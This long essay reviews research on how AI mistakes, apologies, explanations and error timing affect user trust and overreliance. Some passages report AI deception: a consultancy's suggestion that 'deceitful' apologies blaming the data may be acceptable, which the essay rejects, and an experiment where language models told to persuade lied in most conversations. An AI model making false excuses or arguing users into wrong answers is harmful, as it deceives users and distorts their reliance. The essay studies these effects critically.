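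Whether a failure is one of competence or integrity has also mattered less than research on people would suggest. In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) had a robot break a promise in a competitive game. According to Esterwood and Robert, trust after a denial did not differ significantly between the two kinds of failure.

### Apologies for three kinds of chatbot error

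*Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing whether the best repair depends on the kind of mistake. In a preregistered experiment, 162 people read three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user named Alice. In one, Alice said she liked solving problems and working in teams, and the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching. In another, it cited an article that did not exist. In the third, it got the time of her reservation wrong because it overlooked a time zone.

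Alice noticed each mistake, and participants chose between two possible apologies. A rote apology consisted of "I'm sorry" and a corrected answer. An explanatory one added the cause of the mistake, and an empathic one added its effect on Alice.

After the machine gave the wrong time, participants preferred the explanatory apology to the empathic one, and both to the rote one. After it gave biased career advice, they preferred the empathic apology to the other two. The explanatory apology attributed the bias to stereotypes in the training data, which some participants took as an excuse. After it invented a reference, participants had no significant preference among the apologies.

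Overlooking a time zone is a humanlike mistake, while inventing a reference is closer to an alien one. A competent researcher might get the year or journal wrong but is unlikely to make up an article by accident. A person who made one up would probably be lying, so the mistake may also make the chatbot seem dishonest. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* notes that a failure of competence can lead to doubts about integrity.

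The explanations may account for the different preferences. The chatbot blamed the wrong time on a specific oversight that it had corrected. It blamed the invented reference on generating text from patterns in its training data without checking the result, which is a reason to doubt every other reference it gives. Participants also said they would be more willing to trust a chatbot's next answer after the wrong time than after the invented reference.

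Ashktorab and colleagues measured which apology people liked best, not whether it restored their trust or made them use the chatbot again. They also used only one conversation for each kind of error, so any other difference between the conversations could explain the results.

### Blaming the tool or blaming the data

An apology can attribute a mistake to the system itself (an internal attribution) or to something outside it (an external one). *Apologizing artificial intelligence* compared these kinds of apology in two experiments, which the consultancy OwnYourAI has summarised. Participants estimated weights or rated attractiveness with advice from either an AI system or a human expert. After some accurate advice, the adviser made a large error, then said nothing, gave a simple apology, or apologised with an internal or external reason.

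The researchers measured reliance by how far participants moved their estimates towards the advice. On this scale, where 1 usually means adopting the advice completely, reliance fell by 0.45 for the AI system and 0.34 for the human expert when they erred and apologised. Participants' stated confidence in the advice did not show the same difference. A simple apology from the AI system did not significantly restore reliance or confidence.

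Giving a reason for the mistake helped restore reliance in the weight task, but not in the attractiveness task. The reason was either internal (the tool did not yet support certain features of the image) or external (the information fed into the AI system had not included similar images). The external reason restored more reliance, and it worked better for the AI system than for the human expert.

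Both reasons give users almost the same practical warning, to be careful with images of this kind, so the difference in reliance probably has more to do with whether people expect the problem to last. OwnYourAI attributes the difference to an assumption that an AI system's competence is fixed, which resembles Candrian and Scherer's explanation of why people react badly to errors by an "algorithm". On that assumption, a flaw in the tool is permanent, but somebody can always supply better data.

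By contrast, *Owning Mistakes Sincerely* reports an experiment in which 37 participants found AI agents more intelligent, likeable and effective at recovering from errors when the agents accepted the blame than when they shifted it to others. The sample was small, and the experiment measured people's impressions rather than their reliance on advice.

How humanlike the agent seems may explain some of the conflict. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust*, 193 people played an investment game with advice from an AI agent. According to Ashktorab and colleagues' summary, an apology in which the agent blamed itself restored more trust if the agent was humanlike, while one that blamed an outside cause restored more trust if it was machine-like. The University of Michigan's *Robots who goof* (2021) describes a study in which the effect of an attempt to repair trust also often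 depended on how humanlike the robot looked.

No study has varied both the type of repair and how humanlike the *mistake* was. Dewey's pairs of equally useless replies would suit such a study. Researchers could vary the repair after each reply, including no repair at all, then measure whether parents followed the chatbot's next few answers, some right and some wrong.

The result on external attributions also makes it tempting to blame the data when the tool is at fault. According to OwnYourAI, such "deceitful" apologies might be acceptable in some situations, for instance to keep the user of a navigation aid calm. But a false excuse restores reliance without making the next answer more accurate, and it may lead users to look for the problem in the wrong place.

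### When an explanation improves calibration

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with help from an automated aid. They trusted the aid at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

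Explaining why a machine made an alien mistake can make the mistake look humanlike. A detection aid that reports a soldier on an empty hillside seems broken, but much less so to someone who knows that it sometimes mistakes the shadow of a tree for a person. Whether the explanation helps users calibrate their trust depends on what they do with the information.

Suppose an aid gets 95 percent of 80 clear pictures right and 40 percent of 20 pictures with deep shadows, while the user alone would get 70 percent of either kind right.

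| How the user relies on the aid | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores it after seeing an error | 70 |
| Follows it on every picture | 84 |
| Follows it on clear pictures only | 90 |

An explanation that only restores trust raises the score from 70 to 84. If the user also learns from it which pictures to be careful with, the score rises to 90. If the aid were right only 60 percent of the time on both kinds of picture, an explanation that made the user follow the aid again would lower the score from 70 to 60.

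A useful explanation should raise reliance in some cases and lower it in others. An explanation such as "I overlooked the time zone" helps the user decide which answers to check, unlike "I generate text from patterns." An experiment that measures only average trust can't distinguish an explanation that helps people use a system well from one that just reassures them.

In a recent experiment by Konopka and Wiesche, described in TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, 261 people used a conversational AI agent that failed and then tried to restore their trust. Some agents apologised or asked the user where the error was. Others explained the individual decision or offered alternative options. Both approaches restored reported trust to a similar degree, but the explanations led more people to continue using the agent. Continued use is good for the company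 that runs the agent, but whether it is good for the user depends on the quality of the agent's later answers.

### Repeated mistakes

An attempt to repair trust loses credibility if the mistake happens again. In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes and followed them with an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise. After three mistakes, none of these responses had fully restored the robot's trustworthiness in participants' eyes (University of Michigan, *Robot*, 2023).

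Full recovery of trust is a demanding test, and participants may have been right not to trust the robot as much as before. Someone who has watched a machine fail three times should usually trust it less, however well it apologises, unless they have good evidence that the cause is gone. Repairs might still restore part of the lost trust, so the result doesn't mean they are useless. It also doesn't establish that three failures is a threshold for other machines and tasks.

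Repeating the same kind of alien mistake makes a promise to do better worthless, but it might help in one respect, by showing the user a pattern. Someone who has twice seen a pocket calculator give 0.9999999 for a third times three can expect the error and needs no apology for it.

### Early and late mistakes

Studies differ on whether an early or a late mistake reduces trust more. *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) cites one robot study in which a failure at the end of a task damaged trust more than an earlier one, and another in which severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning.

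In one experiment, 364 people watched an AI system classify 14 images, either as security risks for the military or as harmful content on social media. Except in the control groups, the system raised one false alarm, which was either severe or mild and came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust from 1 to 5. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe false alarm came last, compared with 3.35 when a mild one came last. One participant complained, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." The differences between individual conditions were significant only in the military setting.

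The timing of the questionnaire probably contributed to this result. People who saw the false alarm first then saw 13 correct classifications before rating the system, while those who saw it last saw none in between. If a system never changes, users can learn nothing from the order of its successes and failures. If it can change, a late failure may mean that it is getting worse, and an early failure followed by a long run of successes may mean that somebody has fixed it.

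Outside an experiment, early mistakes may do more harm than these ratings suggest. Participants had to view all 14 images, but a new user who gets an absurd first answer can stop using the system and never see later ones. Although a late mistake may lower trust more at that moment, an early one may reduce use more over time.

Freel and colleagues warn that designers could exploit the effect by arranging a system's outputs to end on a success. This would raise trust without making the system more accurate, and users would have no way to notice.

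The timing of the repair matters too. In *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), participants built LEGO cars with instructions from a chat-based AI assistant. They trusted it more when it told them about its mistakes than when it didn't try to repair trust, and early attempts tended to work better. An early warning also spares people from taking the car apart again, so its benefit may come as much from the saved work as from the admission.

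### Recovery through good performance alone

A system may also regain trust by being right from then on, without mentioning its mistakes. The betting experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* show that this can be slow. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. The system was normally right 70 percent of the time and stated higher confidence when it was right.

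After ten ordinary questions, one group saw the system give five wrong answers with stated confidence between 70 and 100 percent, followed by 45 more ordinary questions. In the last 20 questions, this group bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents in a group that had seen no confident errors. But they judged 90 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 92 percent in the other group. They had apparently relearned when to believe the system, but were still reluctant to bet on it.

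This reluctance cost participants money. Each cent they bet won or lost them one cent, so someone who is right 90 percent of the time gains an average of 0.8 cents from every extra cent they bet. But the confident errors had come without warning, and participants had no guarantee that they wouldn't return. A single confident error did not significantly reduce bets.

The researchers asked questions about fictional premises so that participants couldn't look up the answers. Participants therefore couldn't tell whether a wrong answer was close to the truth or absurd, and only the misplaced confidence could seem strange. The experiment also took less than seven minutes on average, whereas people who use a chatbot once a week may forget its mistakes between visits or remember only the worst one.

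### Control instead of an apology

After an apology, the user still has to accept or reject the system's next answer. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would be more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its answers. In their first study, 288 people predicted how real high school students had ranked on a mathematics test. They could base their pay on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, 32 percent chose it, compared with 76 percent when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

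People were more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. In a later study of 816 people, 47 percent chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 71 percent when they could adjust them by up to 10 percentiles, and 68 percent when they could adjust them by up to 2. Those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by 1.33 on average.

The participants in those studies chose before they had seen the model's results. To test whether having control also helps people keep trusting a model after it makes mistakes, Dietvorst and colleagues assigned 818 people to different methods for a first round of ten forecasts, then told them how far off those forecasts had been. Satisfaction with the method and confidence in it fell among people who could not change the model's forecasts but not among those who could, even though the forecasts of those who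 could were, if anything, slightly less accurate. For the next round, 30 percent of those who had some control in the first round relied on the model alone, compared with 12 percent of those who had none.

Letting people adjust a model's forecasts, like explaining the model to them, can raise their trust in it even if it hasn't improved. Here the extra reliance was mostly deserved. In the second round, people who relied on their own forecasts missed by an average of 24.5 percentiles, while those who used the model alone missed by 18.2 and those who adjusted its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9. People chose their own method, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the model was clearly worth using. If a model forecasts worse than its users, letting them adjust it could do harm by making them rely on it more.

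Small adjustments also do little to correct alien mistakes. If a model ranked an outstanding student at the 5th percentile, a user allowed to adjust the forecast by up to 10 percentile points could only raise it to the 15th. Dietvorst and colleagues also tried letting people change 10 of 20 forecasts by any amount. This was about as popular as small adjustments to every forecast, but in one study it left people no more accurate than those who had no control, partly because some made large changes to forecasts that did not need them.

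Users may do better with this freedom when they have information that the model lacks. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research on supply-chain companies in which experts' large changes to computer forecasts improved accuracy, but their small ones did not. If a system is usually right but occasionally absurd, it similarly seems best for users to leave most answers alone and be able to reject the few that are plainly wrong. A parent who asks Dewey about car seats and gets an answer about baby food can't fix it with a small adjustment, but they could reject it and ask for the next-closest match.

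## How plausible mistakes lead to overreliance

Users can recognize an absurd answer and reject it. The parent who asked about car seats and got an answer about baby food lost some trust in the chatbot, but was in no danger of acting on the answer. A plausible mistake is a wrong output that looks right to the person checking it. The user loses no trust in the system at the time and may well act on the output.

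Humanlike mistakes are often plausible, but the two properties can come apart.

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Humanlike mistake | A misspelled name at the top of a letter | A figure copied from the wrong row of a long table |
| Alien mistake | Advice to put glue on pizza | A reference to an article that does not exist |

An invented reference has authors, a title and a year in the right format, so it looks real until somebody searches for it. Whether a mistake is plausible, unlike whether it is humanlike, depends on what the person checking it knows. For example, a wrong dose may look fine to a patient but alarm a pharmacist.

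### Following wrong advice and missing a warning that never came

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes its two usual forms. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong directions from the system, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no warning.

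One of their cases of automation bias involves an ordinary accounting program. The UK Post Office trusted the program's faulty figures despite substantial evidence against them, and 736 people who ran local branches were wrongfully prosecuted. Their example of omission is the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The software failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A few weeks earlier, Tesla's president had missed his exits while testing the system because he was busy with emails and calls.

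Few drivers with their eyes on the road would miss a trailer, so the software's mistake was alien. It was also almost impossible for the driver to notice without looking up, because the system gives no warning both when it fails to detect a danger and when there is none. Errors of omission are therefore almost inherently plausible, even when their cause is strange.

### Why forgiveness can be costly

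Suppose an office can choose between two systems. System A makes more mistakes than System B, but most of its mistakes are obvious, while most of System B's look right.

| Per 100 cases | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | 10 | 6 |
| Share that users catch | 80% | 30% |
| Mistakes that users catch | 8 | 1.8 |
| Mistakes that get through | 2 | 4.2 |

System B is more accurate than System A, but users miss more than twice as many of its mistakes. They are unlikely to notice this. Judging by the mistakes they catch, they would think B is right 98 percent of the time and A 92 percent, when the true figures are 94 and 90. Papenmeier and colleagues' participants likewise overestimated a classifier's accuracy when its mistakes were hard to spot. If strange mistakes also reduce people's trust more than ordinary ones do, people have a second reason to prefer B.

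B may still be the better choice, since correcting A's obvious mistakes takes time. B is better overall if a mistake that gets through is less than about 2.8 times as bad as one the user catches. That could be true of a system that drafts office party invitations, but probably not of one that prescribes drugs.

The share of mistakes that users catch also depends on how carefully they check. If confidence in B makes them careless and they catch only 10 percent of its mistakes, 5.4 get through instead of 4.2. Forgiving a system for a mistake is harmless unless the user also stops looking for others.

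### How often skilled people catch plausible mistakes

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who could program in Python six short tasks to complete with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned participants that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

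Participants rarely failed for lack of trying. In 65 of the 71 cases, they went beyond the required checks, but often what they did could not have revealed the problem. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Participants produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they did not realise what it meant.

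Participants' confidence gave little warning of missed defects. In 34 of the 43 cases in which they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants fixed one defect 8 percent of the time and another 75 percent. A single catch rate for a system, like the 30 percent in the example above, therefore doesn't show how much more often people catch some of its mistakes than others.

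Doctors can be just as vulnerable. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82 to 46 percent.

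*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which medical experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or the expert was wrong to begin with, so the figure does not show how often experts gave in when the AI contradicted a correct judgment. Time pressure did not change the rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

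An experiment with 46 dermatology physicians shows more clearly what makes a wrong answer convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer and the sources it cited. After judging whether each source supported the assistant's answer, physicians could change their own. The assistant raised overall accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

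In 48 cases, the physician was right and the assistant was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought that none of the sources supported the assistant, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought that at least one did. The numbers are small, and physicians who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously. The assistant had retrieved its sources from a library of guidelines, textbooks and case reports, so physicians could not catch the mistake just by checking that a source existed and had to notice that it did not justify the conclusion.

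These results fit a broader finding that people defer more to a system when its output is harder to verify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that finding and describes a simulated study in which wrong AI recommendations made 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without help.

### Cadets and civilians

Training might make people better at resisting wrong advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually got a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer. The researchers attributed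 the recommendation to either an AI system or a human analyst.

On the five easier pictures, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of trials and the public in 45.1 percent. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that military training reduced only the acceptance of bad advice.

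The rejection figures are probably far too high. The researchers counted advice as followed only if a participant switched to it. They say they looked at cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals, 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for the public, are almost exactly the number of easy pictures on which each group should have received AI advice of any kind. The researchers therefore seem to have counted advice as rejected even when it matched a participant's correct answer and the participant kept that answer.

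The rates for following wrong advice are also lower because the totals include trials with correct advice. When Kahn and colleagues analysed only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, so cadets were still less than half as likely to be misled.

It is uncertain whether training caused the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets were much better at the task, identifying 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly. The public identified 52 percent, which is close to chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answer. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the public had also taken part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was more familiar. The experiment did not test errors of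 omission, because participants could change their answer only after receiving a recommendation.

### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to test whether people who follow bad advice learn from it. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability and rated their confidence. They got only about half of the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, and could change their answer after each conversation.

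In the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The table shows how often participants ended up agreeing with the adviser in the fifth.

| Experiment and adviser | Fifth question | Feedback | Adviser previously always right | Right half the time | Never right |
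|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | Participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | Participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | Participant sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, language model | Participant sure | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Participant sure | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

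People relied more on advisers that had been right when they received feedback, but the adviser's record made no detectable difference when they didn't. In the third experiment, an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 48 percent of people, while one that had always been right persuaded 38 percent, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

In the third experiment, the adviser's fifth answer was always wrong, and participants had been 95 percent confident, on average, in their own correct answer. Even so, 67 percent of those who had learned that the adviser was reliable gave up their answer for the adviser's. Deferring to an adviser with a perfect record was not foolish, but the result shows why a rare mistake by a good system can be hard to catch.

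People without feedback resisted some of the false claims. In the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, they accepted its answer 83 percent of the time if it was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. Afterwards, they rated the adviser that was always wrong as having been wrong more often. Yet they followed both advisers equally in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

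Even with feedback, many participants relied on an adviser they didn't trust. In the first experiment, participants rated the adviser that had always been wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, and 61 percent then followed its advice. This was partly because they were so unsure of their own answers that the researchers expected about 40 percent to switch by chance. In the third experiment, the expected rate of switching by chance was about 3 percent, so its results are better evidence of persuasion.

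Conversation made the wrong answers more plausible. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message presenting a wrong answer as correct, and 17 percent of them accepted it, compared with 42 percent of those who had a conversation. However, a humanlike mistake can evidently look right at first but be hard to defend when questioned. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day for ten days was half its final size. The answer is day 9, but day 5 is a tempting mistake. When the language model had to argue for day 5, it gave up 54 percent of the time.

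Across all the conversations in the fourth experiment, language models persuaded people 83 percent of the time and human advisers 65 percent. This doesn't show that people prefer advice because it comes from a machine. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of adviser they had, although most of those with a language model guessed correctly. Those with a human did no better than chance. The models also wrote messages about four times as long and made better arguments than the human advisers, one of whom defended a correct answer by claiming that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall".

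A good record helped the language models much more than it helped the humans. This is compatible with the earlier finding that people abandon a machine faster than a human after bad advice, if they think past performance predicts a machine's future performance better than a human's. The humans may also have lost credit for being right because their explanations were poor.

The study's design limits how far these percentages apply to ordinary chatbots. The researchers told the models to be as persuasive as possible and allowed them to lie, and the models made false statements in 94 percent of the conversations in which they argued for a wrong answer. An ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake may correct it when challenged. Participants also weren't paid for being right, had all five conversations in one session and, in the first three experiments, were students at one university. The 48 percent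 is closer to a measure of what a chatbot told to persuade can do than of how often chatbots mislead people. The need for feedback probably extends to ordinary chatbots, because people usually ask them about things they don't already know.

### Whether strange mistakes keep users alert

If people stop checking a system that seems reliable, an occasional absurd mistake might help by prompting them to start again. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 people before their experiment. One described checking a system's work at first, then leaving it unchecked once it seemed to be doing well. Another said that discovering an invented article "snapped me out of it" and was a reminder to verify things.

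Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* uses an economic model to explain why this can happen even if people behave sensibly. Suppose that checking always reveals the right decision, but takes effort that a worker values at a fifth of a right decision. If an AI system is right 75 percent of the time, checking is worthwhile, because a certain success minus the effort is worth 80 percent of a right decision. The worker checks everything and makes no mistakes. If the system is right 85 percent of the time, checking is no longer worth the effort, so 15 percent of the decisions are wrong. The worker is slightly better off with the more accurate system, but the employer gets worse decisions.

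Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 recruiters to assess job applicants' mathematical ability. Recruiters who knew that their AI system was about 75 percent accurate spent more time on each application and followed the system's advice less often than those whose system was about 85 percent accurate. They also did better on a score that combined their decisions with their confidence, but the difference in the number of correct decisions was not statistically significant. In their West Point paper, Kahn and colleagues cite a review that similarly concluded that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies.

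This evidence is about how often a system fails, or how consistently it performs, rather than how strange its failures are. Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy tasks to surprise users and make them less sure what a tool can do, but their experiment did not measure how carefully people checked the tool's work.

The programming experiment comes closer. Each participant saw two visible defects as well as the silent ones. The visible defects failed the automatic checks and came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the very next task, but in only 1 of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. If seeing a visible defect made participants more careful, one task with correct code was enough to undo the effect. However, the second group had only six people, and overall participants fixed around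 40 percent of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible one in that round.

An effect that brief would do little to protect users. Suppose a system makes 6 plausible mistakes and 2 strange ones in every 100 answers, and each strange mistake raises a user's chance of catching a plausible one from 9 to 50 percent, but only in the next answer. The two answers that follow strange mistakes would contain an average of about 0.12 plausible mistakes, and users would catch about 0.05 more of these than they otherwise would. Users would therefore catch one extra plausible mistake in roughly 2,000 answers, which would also contain 40 strange mistakes.

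A strange mistake might have a more lasting effect if it worked like feedback. People can tell that glue does not belong on pizza without being given the right answer. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments had less reason to trust their own judgment, because the researchers had chosen early questions so that half of their confident answers were wrong. An absurd reply leaves less room for self-doubt, so it might lower reliance where a doubtful one did not. Researchers could test this by giving two groups systems that make the same plausible mistakes and adding obvious strange ones to one of the systems. They could then count how many plausible mistakes each group caught and how many correct answers it rejected.

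Even a user who stays alert has to know where to look for mistakes. The programmers fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second, after seeing which of their first three solutions had failed. They were no more likely to do extra checks than before, but they aimed the checks better and understood the results more often. Practice may explain some of this. A strange mistake is less helpful in showing users where to check, unless the system's plausible mistakes occur in the same kind of work. Someone who catches a chatbot miscounting the letters in a word may start checking its spelling but still not look up its references.

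## Choosing where to use a system and how to check it

An office that adopts an AI system has to decide which tasks to give it and which answers to check. People can't test it on every task first, so they look at a few answers, right and wrong, and guess how it will do on other tasks. Someone who sees it add a column of figures wrongly may stop giving it sums or stop using it altogether. How much the system helps depends on these guesses as well as on its ability.

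### From a few answers to a decision about use

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call this kind of guess the *human generalization function*. It describes how likely a person thinks a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing the model's answer to another.

A model can be at least as good as another on every question and still do worse in practice. In one example, two models answer all arithmetic questions correctly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. People who try Model A soon give it only arithmetic, and it makes no mistakes. People who see Model B solve multivariable problems assume it can do all mathematics, so they also give it single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

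With 100 questions of each kind, Model A gives 100 right answers and no wrong ones, while Model B gives 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Model B's error rate is much higher, but its users also get 100 more right answers. They are worse off than Model A's users only if a wrong answer harms them more than a right one helps, which is likely when nobody checks the answers.

To study how people generalize, Vafa and colleagues asked them to estimate the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. People then saw a model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers trained a program to find pairs that would change them. On average, the program predicted a 46 percent chance that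 people would change their estimate after seeing a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after seeing a right one.

Some of the generalizations were sensible but wrong. After seeing Llama-2 70B answer an economics question about saving and spending, people became more confident that it could do a short sum, but it got the sum wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one question about a football match but not in another with almost the same wording.

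The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's predicted beliefs matched the models' answers. GPT-4 scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally. It scored lowest when the weights suited a cautious user, who relies on a model only if at least 99 percent sure it will be right. Both rankings are now out of date, and the second was always weak, because all eight models scored between 0.379 and 0.392, based on 500 sampled pairs of questions and on beliefs predicted by a program. But a cautious user's results depend mostly on doubting the model where it is wrong, and a more capable model does not necessarily make that easier.

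A later experiment, reported in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), followed people's beliefs from one task to the next. In it, 240 people used a simulated assistant to check grammar, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, they answered themselves or let the assistant answer, then learned the correct answer. The researchers fixed the assistant's accuracy at 30 percent for grammar, 60 percent for travel and 90 percent for pictures.

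People who rated the assistant 10 points higher than others did at the end of one task rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who finished the first task thinking it was right 80 percent of the time would start the second 12 to 16 points more optimistic than someone who finished at 40 percent. People then revised their beliefs about half as fast as Bayes' rule implied, and those beliefs largely determined whether they let the assistant answer.

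Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over of trust between unrelated tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because a system that does badly at one task may well do badly at another, and a new user has little else to go on. The slow correction is more worrying, because someone who first tries an assistant on its worst task may underuse it on its best one for some time, especially without the feedback these participants got.

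An office can't rely on a staff poll alone to tell which of two models works best, because the poll partly measures the models' reputations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that people's opinions of a model changed according to whether it met their expectations, rather than what they produced with it.

### Average quality and local reliability

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) treats choosing tasks for a system as an information problem in which users see average quality but need to know how reliable the system is on their particular task.

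He compares a system to a bridge. The pylons are tasks it can do correctly, and the planks between them are its guesses about everything else. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 20 percent of the distance on short spans and 80 percent on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the *inspection paradox*. It also explains why people often wait longer for a bus than the timetable suggests, since more people arrive at the stop during long gaps between buses than during short ones.

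Gans uses the example of a bridge to explain why models can improve on benchmarks and still surprise their users. The bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, and a walker considers any span over 6 metres unsafe. The average span looks safe, but the walker should stay off the bridge unless they can see the pylons and use only the short spans. Doubling the number of pylons would shrink the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but people would still walk 80 percent of the distance on the longer ones.

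In the full version, the tasks a system can do are scattered at random along a line, with an average of λ per unit of length. The average gap between them is 1/λ, but a randomly placed task falls in a gap with an average length of 2/λ. Within a gap of length X, the expected squared error averages X/6. A user therefore faces an average squared error of 1/(3λ), twice the average for a gap of length 1/λ. Suppose an answer with squared error q is no better than doing without the system. Someone who can't tell good answers from bad should then use the system only if q is at least 1/(3λ).

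At that threshold, a user who relies on every answer gains nothing on average. By Gans's formula, a user who could see each answer's expected error and ignore the bad answers would still get about 34 percent of the benefit of a perfect system. So knowing where a system fails can be valuable even if the system doesn't improve.

The extra error comes from comparing an average over gaps with an average over tasks. If evaluators chose benchmark questions the way users choose theirs, the benchmark would already include this error, and Gans notes that the discrepancy depends on how evaluators choose. Users may also ask mostly about common subjects, on which models have plenty of training data, and would then see fewer errors than they would on tasks spread evenly along the line. A company can test the system on a random sample of its own work instead of guessing which effect is larger.

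### Profiles of strengths and weaknesses

Morris and colleagues propose a jaggedness profile, which roughly shows where a model is strong. For each task, it gives the model's score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of human scores. They suggest capping the result, for instance at 3 in either direction, so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate. The standard deviation of these results across tasks is the *jaggedness index*. In their two-test example, the index fell from 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro.

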